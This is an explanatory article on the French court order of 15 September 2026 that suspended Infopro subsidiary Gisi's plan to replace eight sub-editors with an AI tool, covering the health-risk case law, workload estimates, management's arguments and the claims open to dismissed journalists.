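Eight of the 19 posts were at Gisi, according to an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report in Boursorama's *L'Usine nouvelle, LSA* (2026), which leaves 11 at Groupe Moniteur. French law normally counts dismissals company by company, so Groupe Moniteur was above the threshold of ten for a redundancy plan and Gisi was below it.

Groupe Moniteur's works council met on 8 July to hear two expert reports, one on the economic reason for the dismissals and the other on the workload of the staff who would remain, but the experts had not been able to write them. SNJ-CGT's *PSE à Groupe Moniteur* (2026) explains that management had failed for nine weeks to hand over documents the experts needed, including time-clock records for calculating overtime, the company's estimate of savings from the job cuts, and a description of who would check each article before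 and after the change. Without these documents, nobody outside management could tell how much work the sub-editors did or who would take it over.

The day before the meeting, the labour administration's regional office (Drieets) had sent management two letters requesting much of the same information. It also "strongly" urged the company to extend the procedure by at least a month, not counting August. On 10 July management postponed the 15 July meeting, where the council was due to give its opinion.

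The letters concerned the consultation and did not question whether a publisher may replace sub-editors with AI. Management had good reason to take them seriously, because an administrative court can annul the administration's approval of a redundancy plan if the consultation was defective. Dismissed employees who don't get their jobs back can then claim at least six months' pay.

### The order of 15 September covers eight posts

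In July, Gisi's works council sought an interim order from the civil court in Créteil. On 15 September 2026 the judge suspended Gisi's reorganisation and the dismissal of its eight sub-editors. The order does not cover the 11 posts at Groupe Moniteur, although *Journalister skulle ersättas av AI* (2026), a report in the Swedish trade magazine Journalisten, presents it as freezing the plans for all 19. The labour administration was still examining Groupe Moniteur's redundancy plan at the time. Paquette (2026), in *LSA, l’Usine Nouvelle… la justice retoque le remplacement des journalistes par l’IA*, expects the order to affect that plan. This seems likely because the plan involves the same job in the same group, but the administration has to reach its own decision.

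The council argued that Gisi had not properly measured the sub-editors' workload or worked out who would take over which tasks. It also argued that Gisi had not simulated the tool's new functions in real conditions and had treated all its titles alike. The judge agreed that the plan was a manifestly unlawful disturbance. Journalisten, citing AFP, quotes the finding that without "real simulations" the plan posed a serious and significant risk to the physical and mental health of several categories of employees.

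Gisi must now test the tool in real conditions and produce trial issues to establish what share of the sub-editors' tasks it can do and which it can't. If Gisi ignores the order, it faces a penalty of €8,000 a day for up to three months, or up to about €720,000 in total. The daily penalty is eight times the one in the July 2025 order. The judge refused the council's claim for damages.

### Why a judge can suspend job cuts on health grounds

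French employers must protect their staff's mental as well as physical health, which includes assessing risks before a reorganisation. In 2008 the Cour de cassation upheld the suspension of new working arrangements at one of the engine maker Snecma's factories because they left too few people on duty, putting those workers in danger. It held that an employer may not use its power to manage in a way that compromises employees' health.

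An employer can meet this duty without giving up its plan. In 2015 the same court let the nuclear company Areva outsource the energy supply at its La Hague plant, because the company had taken adequate steps to prevent and monitor stress. In these cases judges decide whether the employer has identified the risks and dealt with them, and leave it to the employer to decide whether the reorganisation is a good idea.

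Gisi's risk can be roughly estimated. Eight sub-editors working the standard French 35-hour week provide 280 hours of work a week. Groupe Moniteur was to get three of the five new editing posts, so Gisi would apparently get two, which provide 70 hours a week. The shares in the table are invented because there is no reliable figure for what the tool can do.

| Share of the work the tool takes over | Hours left for people | Hours the two new editors provide | Result each week |
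|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 112 | 70 | 42 hours fall on other staff |
| 75% | 70 | 70 | No time left to check the tool |
| 90% | 28 | 70 | 42 hours left to check the tool |

On these assumptions, the plan can work only if the tool does well over three quarters of the work. Management accepted that people would still have to check the work the tool took over from the sub-editors. The council argued that management therefore couldn't deny the extra workload. If reporters have to absorb it, they will either work longer or let mistakes through.

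The council's expert also predicted less autonomy, a loss of meaning and conflicts of values, such as when a reporter has to send pages to the printer knowing that nobody has read them properly. French courts accept such strains as health risks, but they are harder to measure than hours, and many reorganisations cause some of them.

This reasoning mainly protects the people who keep their jobs. Losing a job can also damage someone's health, but if that were enough to block a dismissal, French law wouldn't allow any economic dismissals. Gisi's sub-editors have kept their posts for now because the company had not shown how the remaining staff would cope without them. If the trials show that the tool does nearly all the routine work, and Gisi provides enough staff for the rest, it can propose the same eight dismissals again. The decision gives sub-editors no right to their jobs, although the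 European Federation of Journalists called it historic.

The small size of the cuts may also have helped the council. The Tribunal des conflits, which decides whether disputed cases belong in France's civil or administrative courts, ruled in 2020 that the labour administration must check how a redundancy plan deals with health risks. Groupe Moniteur's council would therefore probably have to raise the same arguments with the administration, and then in an administrative court. An employer that cuts fewer than ten jobs avoids the redundancy plan, but a civil judge can then examine the health risks directly.

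### Management's case

Infopro's arguments are known mostly from its opponents' accounts, but some are strong. Correcting spelling and typography is a large part of sub-editing, and generative tools do it quickly and well. The company offered most of the 19 another job. It also says AI will let it maintain the quality of its titles while it concentrates on online publishing.

The staff representatives' best-known objection is that the two subsidiaries are very profitable. In 2024 they earned €38.4 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation on revenue of €141.6 million, a margin of 27.1%. Even a profitable company may use technological change as an economic ground for dismissal. Ribault's conclusion that Infopro could not have an economic ground is therefore mistaken if the company relies on technological change. The figures would matter much more if Infopro argued that it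 needed the cuts to stay competitive. Even then, a company with heavy debts can have a margin like this and make little profit after paying interest.

Management's point about falling print runs is weaker than it sounds, because a sub-editor needs as long to correct a magazine that sells 5,000 copies as one that sells 50,000. Fewer pages would mean less work, and the staff representatives complain that management has kept reducing the number of pages, so Infopro may need fewer sub-editors. That doesn't mean it needs none, especially if it wants to publish more online. According to the representatives, management has refused to have articles on its websites professionally sub-edited at all.

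The realistic trials the court demanded in this case are a small burden compared with the harm if the company is wrong. Producing a few trial issues takes some staff time, but a publisher that has dismissed all its sub-editors can't quickly get them back. This is a reason to require the trials, even though management could also object that companies would not test any other change as thoroughly. A publisher that outsourced sub-editing to a contractor, for example, would not normally have to produce trial issues first.

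### The trials and a possible appeal

Monnier (2026) wrote on 12 October, in *Médias : la bataille des salariés d'Infopro contre l'agent IA de la direction*, that the courts had sided with the staff "for now". No appeal or results from new trials appear to have been reported since. An appeal would not normally suspend an interim order, so Gisi would have to comply in the meantime.

A fair trial of the tool is hard to organise. The eight sub-editors still work at Gisi, and if they quietly correct the tool's mistakes before a trial issue is finished, the tool will look better than it is. If they take no part, the tool may look worse because the two future editors haven't yet learned the job. Gisi would need to record everyone's hours, including the reporters', and have someone compare the errors in the trial issue with those in an ordinary one. It would also have to repeat this for several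 titles, since a weekly news magazine and a technical journal have different deadlines and vocabulary.

The results of Gisi's trials could decide a later dismissal case as well as the interim one. If Gisi dismisses the sub-editors, it will have to prove that technology made their jobs unnecessary, and the trials will be the obvious evidence. A finding that the tool does 90% of the work would help the company a great deal. A finding of 50% would help the employees, although Gisi could still argue that it may give the remaining work to other staff if they have time.

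### What a dismissed journalist can claim

A journalist can bring her own claim only after her employer dismisses her, so Gisi's sub-editors cannot bring one while the suspension lasts. French law entitles dismissed journalists to at least one month's pay for each year of service, up to 15 years, whether or not the dismissal is lawful. If the trials go well and Gisi dismisses a sub-editor who has worked there for ten years and earns €3,000 a month, it would owe her at least €30,000.

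She then has 12 months to go to the *conseil de prud'hommes*. She could argue that the tool does not do her job, that Gisi should have trained her for one of the new editing posts, or that its search for other vacancies was superficial. If she wins, the statutory scale for ten years' service provides three to ten months' pay, or €9,000 to €30,000. The court can propose that she return to her job, but Gisi can refuse. Even the highest award is less than Gisi would save in a year on her salary and payroll charges. A publisher confident in its software might therefore accept the risk of losing.

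If Gisi needs sub-editors after all, it must offer her the job first, provided she asks for this right within a year of leaving. That gives her some protection if the tool soon proves inadequate.

Individual claims over AI are hard to count because many end in private settlements. In a case from a related occupation, a court in Rome in November 2025 upheld the dismissal of a graphic designer whose employer had started using AI for part of the work. The company was also in financial trouble and reorganising, so the ruling does not establish that AI alone would have justified the dismissal.

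Infopro's figure of 19 does not include sub-editors on fixed-term contracts. The publisher can let such a contract expire without citing AI or any other reason. A sub-editor who has worked on successive contracts can ask the *conseil de prud'hommes* to treat them as a single permanent job if she was filling a lasting need. If the court agrees, the end of the last contract counts as a dismissal, which is normally unjustified because the publisher gave no reason for it.
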